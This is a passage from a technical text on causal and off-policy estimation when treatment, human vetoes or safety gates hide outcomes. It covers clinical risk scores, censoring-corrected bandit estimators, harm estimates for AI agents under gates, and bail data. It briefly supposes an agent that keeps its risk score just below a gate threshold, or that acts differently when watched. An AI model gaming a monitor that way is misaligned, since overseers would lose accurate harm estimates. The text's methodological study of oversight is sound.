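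An analyst can also count treatment as a *competing event*, one that prevents the event of interest from being seen. There are then two quantities to keep apart. The *cause-specific hazard* is the rate of deterioration among patients who have neither deteriorated nor received treatment so far, which is one in five on day 2. The *cumulative incidence* is the share of all patients who deteriorate before any treatment. It adds up the hazards, each multiplied by the probability that a patient has had neither event yet:

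F(t) = Σ P(neither event before tᵢ) × dᵢ/nᵢ = 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

This is simply the two patients out of ten who deteriorated.

The cumulative incidence can fall because clinicians treat patients faster, even if the patients' health is unchanged. If untreated patients deteriorate at a constant rate of 2% a day and clinicians treat them at the same rate, half will eventually deteriorate before treatment. If clinicians treat 8% a day, only a fifth will, although the hazard is still 2%. Treatment can also lower the hazard if clinicians pick out the sickest patients, because those who remain have a lower hazard than the same ward would have without treatment. Neither quantity therefore gives the untreated risk, which is a hypothetical in the sense of the ICH guideline.

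### Weighting the patients who went untreated

Inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW), the correction from the first section, can estimate that risk from the untreated patients. Let Y be 1 if a patient would deteriorate without treatment and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if clinicians treat the patient and 0 otherwise. Let X be the patient's recorded characteristics and G(X) the probability that a patient with those characteristics goes untreated. The goal is to estimate E[Y], the average of Y over all patients, when Y is observed only if A = 0.

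The method counts each untreated patient 1/G(X) times and each treated patient zero times. Among patients with the same X, the average of this weighted outcome is

E[(1 − A)Y / G(X) | X] = E[1 − A | X] × E[Y | X] / G(X) = E[Y | X].

The first step splits the average of a product into a product of averages. This is valid only if treatment is unrelated to the unseen outcome among patients with the same X, a condition called *exchangeability*. In the second step, E[1 − A | X] cancels with G(X) because both are the probability of going untreated given X. Averaging over all values of X then gives E[Y].

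Dividing by G(X) requires *positivity*, so some patients of every kind must go untreated. The method also requires *consistency*, meaning that an untreated patient's actual outcome is Y.

In the hypothetical hospital, the calculation looks like this:

| Group | Untreated | Deteriorated | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 900 | 18 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1,000 | 20 |
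| High risk | 250 | 50 | 1/0.25 = 4 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total | 1,150 | 68 (5.9%) | | 2,000 | 220 (11%) |

The untreated patients have a rate of only 5.9% because most of them are low-risk. Weighting restores the original mix and gives the true rate of 11%.

Now suppose the clinicians treat the same number of patients in each group but choose them more accurately, because they notice signs that nobody records, such as a grey complexion. Their treated patients include 180 of the 200 high-risk patients who would deteriorate without treatment and 10 of the 20 low-risk ones. Among the untreated, 20 high-risk and 10 low-risk patients deteriorate. The weights stay the same because they depend only on how many patients clinicians treat in each group. The weighted total is 20 × 4 + 10 × 1.11, or about 91 deteriorations, which gives a rate of 4.6% instead of 11%.

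An analyst cannot detect this error from the record. Without exchangeability, the record gives only bounds like those in the first section, which here are 1.5% and 44%.

### Ending follow-up on purpose

Patients often start treatment after weeks or months, so an analyst needs weights that change over time. In this setting, Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, use *artificial censoring*. The analyst chooses a treatment strategy, such as "never treat", and ends each patient's follow-up when the patient departs from it. The censoring is artificial because the record may well show what happened next, but the analyst excludes those later events because they belong to a different strategy.

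At each visit, a model estimates the probability that a patient stays on the strategy, given the patient's history. The patient's weight is one divided by the product of these probabilities. If a patient had a 90%, 80% and 50% chance of going untreated at three visits and went untreated each time, the product is 0.36 and the patient counts as about 2.8 patients. A weighted Kaplan-Meier estimate then uses sums of these weights instead of numbers of patients. Exchangeability and positivity must hold at every visit, and the model of treatment decisions must be correct.

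Keogh and van Geloven tested the method on simulated patients, for whom they could generate what would have happened if everyone had followed the strategy. They compared the method with the simpler practice of checking predictions only on patients who followed the strategy. For the "never treat" strategy, the simpler practice made a correct model look poorly calibrated and overstated how well the model ranked patients. One reason may be that patients who die early have little time to start treatment and so stay in the selected group, while those who live longer are more likely to be treated and leave it.

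Weighting gave correct results when its assumptions held. When the researchers deliberately violated an assumption, the results were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were less biased than those of the simpler practice. How far this applies to a real hospital depends on whether the assumptions are violated as mildly there as in the simulations.

They also applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. Their models predicted the risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. After weighting, the ratio of observed to predicted risk was 0.98 without a transplant and 1.06 with one. The "observed" risks are estimates that rely on the assumptions, since nobody can see how transplant recipients would have fared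 on the waiting list.

### Monitoring a score through untreated patients

A hospital also needs to notice when a score stops working. Since treatment changes the outcome, one approach is to check the score only on untreated patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines when this works. Four of the six researchers were at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software.

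Overall measures such as the error rate or the AUC are misleading, because they depend on which patients go untreated. Suppose clinicians in the hypothetical hospital come to trust the score and treat 95% of the high-risk group instead of 75%, again without singling out patients within it. The rate of deterioration among untreated patients falls from 5.9% to 2.9%, although neither the patients nor the score has changed. Such shifts can make the score seem to have worsened when it hasn't, or hide a real decline in its performance.

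But the rates within each group are still 2% and 20%. Feng and colleagues therefore propose monitoring calibration, which compares outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. They prove that data from untreated patients are enough to do this if exchangeability holds.

A weaker condition can also be enough to detect a change in the true rate. Clinicians may select patients using signs that nobody records, as long as the resulting bias at each score stays constant over time. With the perceptive clinicians, untreated high-risk patients had a rate of 8% when the true rate was 20%. If the true rate rises to 25% and the gap remains 12 points, the rate among untreated patients rises to 13%. The hospital can then tell that the true rate has risen by five points, though it still doesn't know the true rate itself.

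Their monitoring procedure adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions patient by patient, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It sets the limit by simulating many series of outcomes in which nothing has changed. In simulations with a target of 10% false alarms, the rate was too high when the procedure started with data from few patients, but came close to the target as the starting data grew.

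The researchers then simulated clinicians who trust the score too much, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below. When risk changed most among high-risk patients, this trust considerably delayed the alarm, because few of the affected patients went untreated. It made little difference when equally large changes occurred among low-risk patients. In another simulation, clinicians began to rely more on an unrecorded sign just as the patients' risk changed, and the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this unlikely, since clinicians would have to know exactly when the score began to fail. But a pandemic, for example, could change patients and treatment habits at the same time.

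Their real-data example comes from such a period. They used the records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco, to test how a score for nausea after surgery would have performed. They counted patients who received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs as untreated. They trained the model on data up to May 2019 and began monitoring that December. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun that May.

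They name several possible causes, including a different mix of patients during the pandemic and a new departmental practice for giving anti-nausea drugs. If the new practice changed which patients went untreated in ways the score doesn't capture, the alarm may partly reflect that change. The replay also can't show how clinicians' trust in the score would have affected treatment, because they were not using it.

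### Ranking severity instead of predicting outcomes

Dyagilev and Saria use comparisons of severity instead of relying on the later outcome. Clinicians find it hard to give a number for how ill a patient is, but they can often tell which of two patients is worse off, or whether one patient was worse on Monday or Tuesday. These comparisons are about the patient's condition at the time, so they depend less on whether treatment later prevents a crisis.

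Their method learns a severity score g(x) from a patient's measurements x. For every pair in which x is the more severe state and x′ the less severe one, training penalises the score unless

g(x) − g(x′) ≥ 1.

A second penalty discourages sudden jumps in the score, because sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection that the researchers study, develops gradually. This penalty is the square of the change in score divided by the time between measurements. The pairs can come from clinicians or from guidelines that divide a disease into stages. The researchers used guidelines in their test on hospital records.

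The resulting scores ranked severity and detected later adverse events better than established clinical scores did. In simulated data, they were also less affected by a change in treatment habits than scores trained on outcomes. But they provide rankings, not probabilities. A hospital could use them to decide whom to see first, but not to estimate what share of its patients would deteriorate without treatment. The test on adverse events also has the original problem, since treatment prevented some of those events.

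### Asking experts what would have happened

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies without anyone learning whether they would have woken up. Counting all these patients as failures to recover would train a model to predict when doctors withdraw life support.

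The outcome was unknown in this sense for 1,429 of the 2,497 patients at one medical centre. Doctors had withdrawn or limited treatment for 867 of them, and the other 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest before anyone could see whether they would recover. In an earlier study, three to five experts read a summary of each case and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive with continued treatment. They chose from seven categories, from no chance to more than 50%, and most of their answers were 1% or less.

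Among the other 1,068 patients, 68% recovered, so a model trained only on them learns that recovery is common. Shen and colleagues compared such a model with versions also trained on the experts' estimates. The Brier score below is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and lower is better. The last column is the average difference between the model's prediction and the experts' estimate.

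| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Difference from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models have nearly identical AUCs. But for patients whose outcome nobody saw, the first model's predictions differ from the experts' by 41 percentage points on average. The strongly adjusted model's predictions agree with the experts', but they greatly underestimate the chance of recovery for patients who did recover. This may be because the models use only a few early measurements. If patients with the same measurements recovered in one group and seemed hopeless in the other, no single prediction can fit both groups.

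A model that agrees with the experts can also be wrong, because the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment, and no later observation can correct them. Shen and colleagues describe the experts' estimates as imperfect reference points rather than true outcomes. They still consider weighting hard to justify here, because the decision to withdraw treatment depends on the same prognosis the model is supposed to provide, and possibly on things doctors noticed at the bedside but didn't record.

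### Patients managed without the score

Liley and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy, in which the hospital doesn't calculate scores for a randomly chosen group of patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues develop this idea of a *hold-out set*. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has risks of its own, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. Women in the hold-out set would receive the best care available without the score, and the hospital would train the next version of the score on their outcomes.

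Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say it would not be enough to look only at women who had a score but took no aspirin. Feng and colleagues' result allows something similar, but only under exchangeability or a constant bias. The hold-out set, by contrast, is representative because it is selected at random, but it removes only the influence of the score. Doctors still treat women who seem to be at risk, so the outcomes show the risk under ordinary care rather than with no treatment.

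A larger hold-out set makes the score more accurate for everyone else but leaves more patients without its benefit. Suppose a health system has 100,000 patients. Going without the score causes a patient one unit of harm on average, and errors in a score trained on n held-out patients cause each of the other patients 10/n units. The total harm is 10,090 units if 100 patients are held out, 1,990 if 1,000 are, and 10,090 again if 10,000 are.

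Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with regular updates and a well-chosen hold-out set, the total cost grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, this limit is four times as high, so the limit per patient halves. The proof assumes that patients' risks change gradually and that a score's squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of patients it learns from. If a method leaves a lasting bias in the score, the total cost grows in proportion to N.

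A hospital can also study a score's effect without a holdout group, by comparing patients just above the treatment threshold with those just below it. The usual form of this comparison assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk* (2025) explains that this assumption fails when a score is updated on new data, because each treated patient changes the data used to score the next. The comparison also measures only the effect of treatment near the threshold, not the untreated risk of the sickest patients.

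A hold-out set is ethically difficult because some women would have a higher risk of pre-eclampsia so that later patients could have a better score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it can be unethical not to have one, because the alternatives expose the whole population to an inaccurate score. Their argument compares total harm, so it doesn't settle whether a hospital may put a particular patient at higher risk, or whether it must first ask for her consent. If many women refused, those who agreed might differ from the rest, and the hold-out set would no longer be a random sample.

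## Judging a new policy from logs in which some actions never ran

A hospital that wants to know its patients' untreated risk needs to estimate the results of a "never treat" policy. Companies want similar estimates for other policies, such as a new rule for sending coupons or a new version of an AI agent. A live trial can be expensive or dangerous, so analysts often estimate the new policy's results from a log recorded under another policy. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*.

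### Weighting the actions that ran

In the simplest setting, the *contextual bandit*, a system sees a case x, takes one action a and receives a reward r, and nothing carries over to the next case. The log contains the reward for the action taken but not for the alternatives. Let π₀ be the policy that produced the log and π the new one. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) gives each logged case the weight

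w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

and averages the weighted rewards over all n cases:

V_IPS = (1/n) Σ w r.

The denominator is the *propensity*, the old policy's probability of taking the logged action. The weighting of untreated patients in the previous section has the same form, with "never treat" as the new policy.

For example, a customer-service agent handles 1,000 refund requests. It checks the order first in a random 10% of them and pays the rest at once. The new policy would always check. Of the 100 checked requests, 60 end well and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Each checked request has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and the other 900 have a weight of 0, so the estimate of the new policy's average reward is (60 × 10)/1,000 = 0.6.

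An analyst can also train a model q(x, a) to predict the reward of any action. The *doubly robust* (DR) estimator combines this model with the weights:

V_DR = (1/n) Σ [ Σₐ π(a | x) q(x, a) + w (r − q(x, a_logged)) ].

The first term is the model's prediction for the new policy, and the second corrects it using the model's errors on logged cases. If the model predicts 0.5 for every check, its errors on the 100 checked requests add up to 60 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.5 = 10. With a weight of 10, they add 0.1 to the prediction, which gives 0.6 again. If the analyst wrongly believes that the agent checked 20% of requests, the weights are 5 and IPS gives 0.3. But if the model correctly predicts 0.6, its errors cancel out and DR still gives 0.6. DR works if either the propensities or the model is right.

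The doubly robust (DR) estimator isn't always the most accurate. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, compared estimators on simulated office tools, where running each policy gave its true value. With linear models, the average error was 0.014 for the reward model alone and 0.027 for DR. When conditions shifted, the reward model's error was 0.095 and DR's was 0.023.

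### Customers who drop out of view

Both estimators assume that the log contains the whole outcome of each action. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring*, study the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a customer's departure. Let L be this time and C the time at which observation ends. The log contains only the earlier of the two, T, and which one it was. They aim to estimate the share of cases in which the event would not have happened by time t under the new policy. Let S(x, a, t) be the probability that the event has not happened by time t for a case x and an action a.

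A naive analyst would use IPS with a reward of 1 if T is later than t and 0 otherwise. A customer who drops out of view on day 10 then counts as if the event had happened that day. If G(t | x, a) is the probability that observation lasts beyond t, the average reward is S × G instead of S, so the bias is

E[S(x, a, t) (G(t | x, a) − 1)],

averaged over the actions of the new policy. This is never positive. If 80% of customers stay beyond t but only half are still under observation, the naive estimate is 40%. Ordinary DR has the same bias because it corrects its model with the same wrong rewards.

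Kubota and colleagues add the censoring weight to both estimators. Let 1{T > t} be 1 if T is later than t and 0 otherwise. Then

V_IPCW-IPS = (1/n) Σ w 1{T > t} / G(t | x, a),

V_IPCW-DR = (1/n) Σ [ Σₐ π(a | x) S(x, a, t) + w (1{T > t} / G(t | x, a) − S(x, a_logged, t)) ],

where G and S are now estimates from models. Dividing by G turns the average reward of S × G back into S. The researchers prove that the estimators are unbiased under these conditions:

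- The old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.
- Among cases with the same x and a, the time of the event is unrelated to the time at which observation ends.
- The model of G is correct.
- For IPCW-IPS, the propensities are correct. For IPCW-DR, either the propensities or the model of S is correct.

IPCW-DR is therefore not robust to errors in G, even if the model of S is perfect. Heavy censoring also makes both estimators noisy, because their variance contains the term S/G − S². With S = 0.8, this term is 0.16 without censoring, 0.96 if half the cases are censored by time t and 7.36 if 90% are. The outcome model in IPCW-DR removes another source of variance but not this one.

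In simulations with ten possible actions, the naive estimators stayed biased however large the log was, while the corrected estimators' errors shrank as it grew. The researchers then built a test from customer records of the Starbucks app, with the time from an offer to the next purchase as the outcome. They trained a model on 60% of the records, added some complications and used it as the truth. They cut off observation at random times that depended on customers' income and age. The total error below is the mean squared error (the squared bias plus the variance).

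| Estimator | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 29.2 | 1.5 | 30.7 |
| IPS | 213.7 | 3.1 | 216.7 |
| DR | 188.5 | 1.6 | 190.1 |
| IPCW-IPS | 1.4 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| IPCW-DR | 4.4 | 6.4 | 10.7 |

After taking square roots, the typical error falls from about 14.7 with IPS to 3.3 with IPCW-DR, apparently in hours. The researchers deliberately used models that were too simple for the purchase times. But the artificial censoring had exactly the form that their censoring model assumes, so the experiment was an easy test of that model, which has to be right for the method to work.

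The correction mattered less for choosing a policy. Policies trained to shorten the time to purchase within a budget averaged 39.1 with ordinary DR and 38.2 with IPCW-DR. One likely reason is that a bias doesn't change the order of the policies much if it lowers all their estimates by similar amounts.

### From an expired offer to a human veto

Observation in this study ends when an offer expires or the researchers stop it, not because anyone vetoes an action. To apply the method to an AI agent, an analyst would treat harm as the event and an intervention as the end of observation. The naive estimate would overstate how dangerous the agent is because it would count every intervention as a harm, as the combined rate of 4.4% in the first section does. Deleting the stopped runs would make the agent look too safe.

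The corrected estimate is right only if the log contains everything that both prompts the overseer to step in and predicts harm. Every kind of run must also have some chance of continuing. The model of interventions must be correct, and it may need several earlier steps as input, since the people supervising robots in *Q-OIL* reacted to stalled progress. Until the intervention, the agent must behave as it would if nobody were watching.

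Kubota and colleagues distinguish censoring from outcomes that are missing for unrecorded reasons, because a censored case at least shows that the event had not happened yet. A human stop can involve both, since the log may show that a run was harmless for 12 steps but not that the overseer stopped it because of something only they noticed.

*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) argues that a pricing system can learn its starting point from old prices without weights if a person approves or overrides each price. But that argument is about a system that keeps its approver, so it doesn't help a company that wants to remove the approver.

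### An action worth −100 that never ran

Weighting can make rare actions count for more, but it can't do anything with an action that never ran. Suppose that ordinary actions earn 1 and that a gate always blocks one action that would cost 100. A new policy would take the blocked action in 1% of cases. Without the gate, it would earn on average

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The log contains only ordinary actions, each with a reward of 1. The new policy takes them 99% as often as the old one did, so inverse propensity scoring (IPS) weights each by 0.99 and estimates the policy's average reward as 0.99. The policy looks almost perfect even though it loses slightly more than it earns, and a larger log would not change the estimate.

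*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the bias of IPS is minus the expected reward from actions that the old policy never took. Here the bias is −(0.01 × −100) = 1, the difference between the estimate of 0.99 and the true value of −0.01. IPS in effect counts the reward for every such action as 0. DR does no better in this example. Its reward model, trained on ordinary actions, would probably predict a reward of about 1 for the blocked one, and no logged case could correct that prediction, so the estimate would be 1.00.

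An analyst can estimate the size of the gap from the log, because Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight and the share of choices without support add up to 1. The average weight of 0.99 therefore means that the new policy takes unlogged actions 1% of the time. In a real log, where weights vary, random error can easily hide a gap this small. If the rarest logged action had a propensity of 1%, the researchers' formula would require about 740 million cases to guarantee the average weight to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure. An analyst who knows the gate's rule can instead count how often the new policy would choose a blocked action.

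Sachdeva and colleagues propose three remedies:

- *Restricting the actions* means that the new policy may take only actions that the old one sometimes took in the same situation. In the example, the policy would then earn 1. But it could never take a useful action that the gate had wrongly blocked, and the company would have to keep consulting the old policy.
- *Extrapolating the rewards* means filling in a value for each missing action. With the worst possible reward, −100, the estimate in the example is correct. With a prediction from ordinary actions, it is about 1.00.
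- *Restricting the policies* means accepting only policies that take unlogged actions in at most a share κ of cases. With κ = 0.5%, the policy in the example would not qualify.

They tested these remedies on image classification and on credit-card data. Restricting the actions did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best one. Restricting the policies did well, and so did DR, which extrapolates with its model, but DR got worse when its model lacked relevant inputs. They therefore recommend restricting the policies. But the rewards in these tests had a range of only 1, and the possible loss from this method is κ times the range of rewards. In the example, that range is 101, so even κ = 1% would allow a loss of 1.01, as much as the policy could gain at best.

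Extrapolation is more likely to work if the gate blocks an action only in some situations. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) distinguishes such actions from those that never occur in the log, because a model can learn something from the situations where an action did run. An agent's log might contain many deletions of temporary files but none of a customer database. The results of deleting temporary files are of little use for predicting what happens when the database is deleted, even though the two commands may differ by only a few characters.

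Without an assumption about the missing reward, the log can only narrow the policy's value to a range. If the blocked action's reward could be anything from −100 to 1, the policy's value is between −0.01 and 1.00. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, warns against taking such a range as a sign of a weak method, since a range is the correct answer when support is missing.

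A company may still be able to tell which of two policies is better. Li points out that unsupported actions cancel out of the comparison if both policies take them in the same cases. Suppose two versions of an agent both take the blocked action in the same 1% of cases, and the newer one earns a reward of 1.2 instead of 1 in the other 99%. The newer version is better by 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.2, however much harm the blocked action would do. This comparison doesn't show whether either version is safe to run without the gate.

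The surest remedy is to collect the missing data. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, use the log for actions it covers well and try only the others. That is reasonable for film recommendations, but an action that causes a loss of 100 should be tried in a sandbox. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe a trade-off that arises when a company decides how to collect its log. Choosing mostly high-reward actions makes the estimates less noisy, but the log may then lack actions that a future policy would take. For AI agents, Zhao and colleagues advise logging under the most permissive gate that is still safe.

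### Fifty steps under a gate

Most agents take many actions per task, and small chances of intervention add up. If an overseer has a 5% chance of stepping in at each of 50 steps, a run finishes untouched with a probability of

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077.

Out of 1,000 runs, about 77 finish, and each counts about 13 times. A single harmful run therefore raises the estimated harm rate by 1.3 percentage points. If the true rate is 2%, an analyst would expect one or two harmful runs among the 77, so the estimate could be 0%, 1.3%, 2.6% or more by chance. With 100 steps, only about six runs finish, and each counts 169 times.

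This example assumes that all runs have the same risk of intervention. If the overseer is good, dangerous runs have a much higher risk. A run with a 20% chance of intervention at every step finishes without intervention about once in 70,000 attempts. Positivity holds because the chance of finishing this way is never zero, but a log of ordinary size would contain no dangerous run that did.

Evaluating a different agent adds a second set of weights. Suppose the new agent always takes one action at each step, and the old one took it 90% of the time. The old agent matches the new one for 50 steps in only 0.5% of runs. If interventions are unrelated to these choices, about one run in 2,500 both matches and finishes without an intervention. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) reported that a lack of matching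 cases became a problem beyond about ten steps in its simulations.

Leete, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning for Right Censored Data*, try to avoid this double weighting. They study how long HIV patients stay on a drug combination. Instead of dropping censored patients and giving the others more weight, they replace each censored time with an estimate of the full time:

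E[T | x, a, T > y],

where T is now the full time on the treatment and y is the time at which the patient dropped out of view. If a patient was in view for two years and similar patients who reached two years stayed on the drugs for five on average, the analysis uses five. This keeps all patients in the data and reduces the noise. It still assumes that censoring is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same records, and it needs similar patients who stayed in view for longer. For an agent that a gate always stops at a certain point, there are no such runs.

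Rerunning the agent from a saved state, as Zhao and colleagues did, needs no weights. The restored sandbox may behave differently from the live system, but they prove that if no probability differs by more than γ between the two, the estimated harm rate is off by at most γ times the share of runs that need a rerun. With γ = 5% and a share of 20%, the error is at most one percentage point.

### When the overseer knows more than the log

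All these weights can be wrong if overseers react to things that nobody recorded. Analysts can't tell from the log how strong these influences are, so they use a *sensitivity analysis*, in which they assume a limit on that strength and calculate how far off the estimate could be.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, express this limit as a number Γ. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Γ is the largest factor by which the true odds of the logged action may differ from the odds that an analyst calculates from recorded information. Γ = 1 means no hidden influence. If the calculated weight is W, the true weight is between

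1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1).

For example, the perceptive clinicians in the previous section left 250 of 1,000 high-risk patients untreated, so each untreated patient counts four times. Of the 250, 20 deteriorated, which gives an estimated risk of 8%, but the true untreated risk was 20%. With Γ = 2, each weight can be anything from 2.5 to 7, so the 20 patients represent between 50 and 140 of the 1,000, and the risk is between 5% and 14%. With Γ = 3, the range is 4% to 20%, which just includes the true risk.

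For the 10,000 tasks in the first section, where nothing in the log distinguished dangerous tasks from harmless ones, Γ would have to be 96. Analysts often choose Γ by leaving out each recorded variable in turn and checking how much the odds change, as *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) does. This works if hidden influences are about as strong as recorded ones, but an overseer who sees a dangerous command may be reacting to something much more informative than anything in the log. With no limit on Γ, the bounds are typically vacuous, as *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) notes.

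Kallus and Zhou use the range of weights to choose a policy. They compare each candidate with a baseline, such as current medical practice, under the weights that make the candidate look worst relative to that baseline. They then pick the candidate that does best in this comparison. If the baseline is among the candidates and Γ is large enough, the chosen policy can't be worse than the baseline, apart from random error that shrinks with more data. The method also requires every action to have some chance of occurring, so it doesn't help with an action that a gate always blocks.

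Kallus and Zhou tested their method on data about hormone therapy after menopause. An observational study had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but a randomised trial had to stop the therapy early because heart disease increased. Policies they learned from the observational data without allowing for hidden influences did harm when judged by the trial data, while their method could improve on the baseline.

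In long tasks, a weak hidden influence on actions can badly bias an estimate. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a hidden, fair coin flip decides the outcome and the actions have no effect. At each step, the decision-maker takes action 1 with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ) if the coin landed on success and 1/(1 + √Γ) otherwise. With Γ = 1.2, these probabilities are 52.3% and 47.7%. Among runs with action 1 at all 50 steps, successes outnumber failures by about 95 to 1 (1.2²⁵). Off-policy evaluation would therefore put the success rate of "always take action 1" at 99%, when it is 50%.

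The bounds can be useful if hidden information affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulate patients with sepsis. Doctors use unrecorded information to decide whether to give antibiotics on arrival, then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. Antibiotics are the better choice in this simulation, and the true Γ is 5. A simple bound, which multiplies or divides each weight by Γ, can confirm the advantage only up to Γ = 1.75. The researchers' method also requires the unseen outcomes to be consistent with one another, and confirms the advantage up to Γ = 5.6. A similar method could work for an agent if a person approves its plan at the start and never intervenes again, but not if the person watches every step.

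### Just above and just below the threshold

If a gate has a fixed threshold, an analyst can learn about the cases it blocks from those it barely lets through. Suppose a program gives each task a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks every task above 0.90. Tasks that score 0.89 and 0.91 probably have similar risks, though only the first would run. If 8% of the tasks that score between 0.88 and 0.90 end in harm, about 8% of those between 0.90 and 0.92 would do so if they ran, or slightly more if the rate rises with the score. With 150 tasks in the upper band, moving the threshold to 0.92 would cause roughly 12 more harms.

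*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to several actions and many inputs. For each case, the method calculates how often the old policy takes each action in a small neighbourhood of similar cases. The old policy always takes the same action far from a threshold but takes both actions near one, so the method uses the cases near thresholds to estimate the difference in reward between the two actions. The estimate is valid only if nothing else makes the average reward jump at the threshold. An agent that has learned to keep its score just below 0.90 would violate this condition.

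To evaluate policies that change decisions far from the threshold, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference in outcome between two actions is the same in all cases. This is almost certainly false for a safety gate, because if the score is useful, a task scored 0.99 should be much more dangerous than one scored 0.91. Even if the assumption is false, the estimate still describes cases at the threshold, so the method suits small changes to the threshold but not the removal of the gate.

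They applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers received a coupon. The estimates suggested that sending the coupon to more customers would bring in more revenue than it cost.

Human overseers rarely follow an exact threshold, but some are stricter than others. Researchers studying bail decisions have used such differences between judges in a similar way.

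## Bail decisions, where judges decide which outcomes are seen

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on what the defendant would do if released, such as miss a court date or commit another crime. Over 60% of Americans live in places where judges can consult a risk-assessment tool, according to Liu and colleagues. But anyone who trains or tests such a tool has outcomes only for the defendants judges released.

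*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) addresses this difficulty. Let x be the recorded information about a defendant. Let D be 1 if the judge releases the defendant, and Y be 1 if the defendant would miss a court date if released. The tool should estimate P(Y = 1 | x), but the data show only P(Y = 1 | x, D = 1).

Suppose judges release people with long criminal records only when a relative comes to court to vouch for them, and nobody records this. Most of those released then return for trial, so a model trained on them will underestimate the risk that people with long records won't return. Testing the model on other released defendants won't reveal the error, because those with long records had a relative in court too.

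As with stricter and looser gates in the first section, evidence is missing on only one side. The record shows what jailing a released person would have prevented, but not what a jailed person would have done if released.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law requires judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in the working data, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on age, current charge and criminal history. Its AUC among released defendants was 0.707, but this doesn't show whether the model would improve decisions, because that also depends on how well judges already rank defendants by risk. Even an accurate model couldn't help judges whose ranking was already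 perfect, while a weak one could help judges who released people at random.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants in the riskiest 1% by the model's estimate, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and still thought jail too harsh. A single judge's releases aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

### Shrinking a lenient judge's list

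Lakkaraju and Kleinberg's method, *contraction*, uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. Here is a small example with invented numbers:

1. A court assigns 100 defendants at random to a lenient judge and 100 to a strict one. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss a court date. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 do.
2. An analyst ranks the lenient judge's 90 releases by the model's predicted risk.
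3. The analyst removes the 20 riskiest, as if the judge had jailed them too. Nine of them had missed a court date.
4. This leaves 70 people and 18 − 9 = 9 missed dates.
5. The strict judge also released 70, with 12 missed dates, so the model chose the additional 20 better than the strict judge did.

Removing 20 people at random would have left about 14 missed court dates, so the strict judge does better than chance but worse than the model. The analyst can make this comparison without guessing what a jailed person would have done.

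The comparison requires the two judges to see similar defendants. In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and found no sign that lenient judges received different kinds of defendants.

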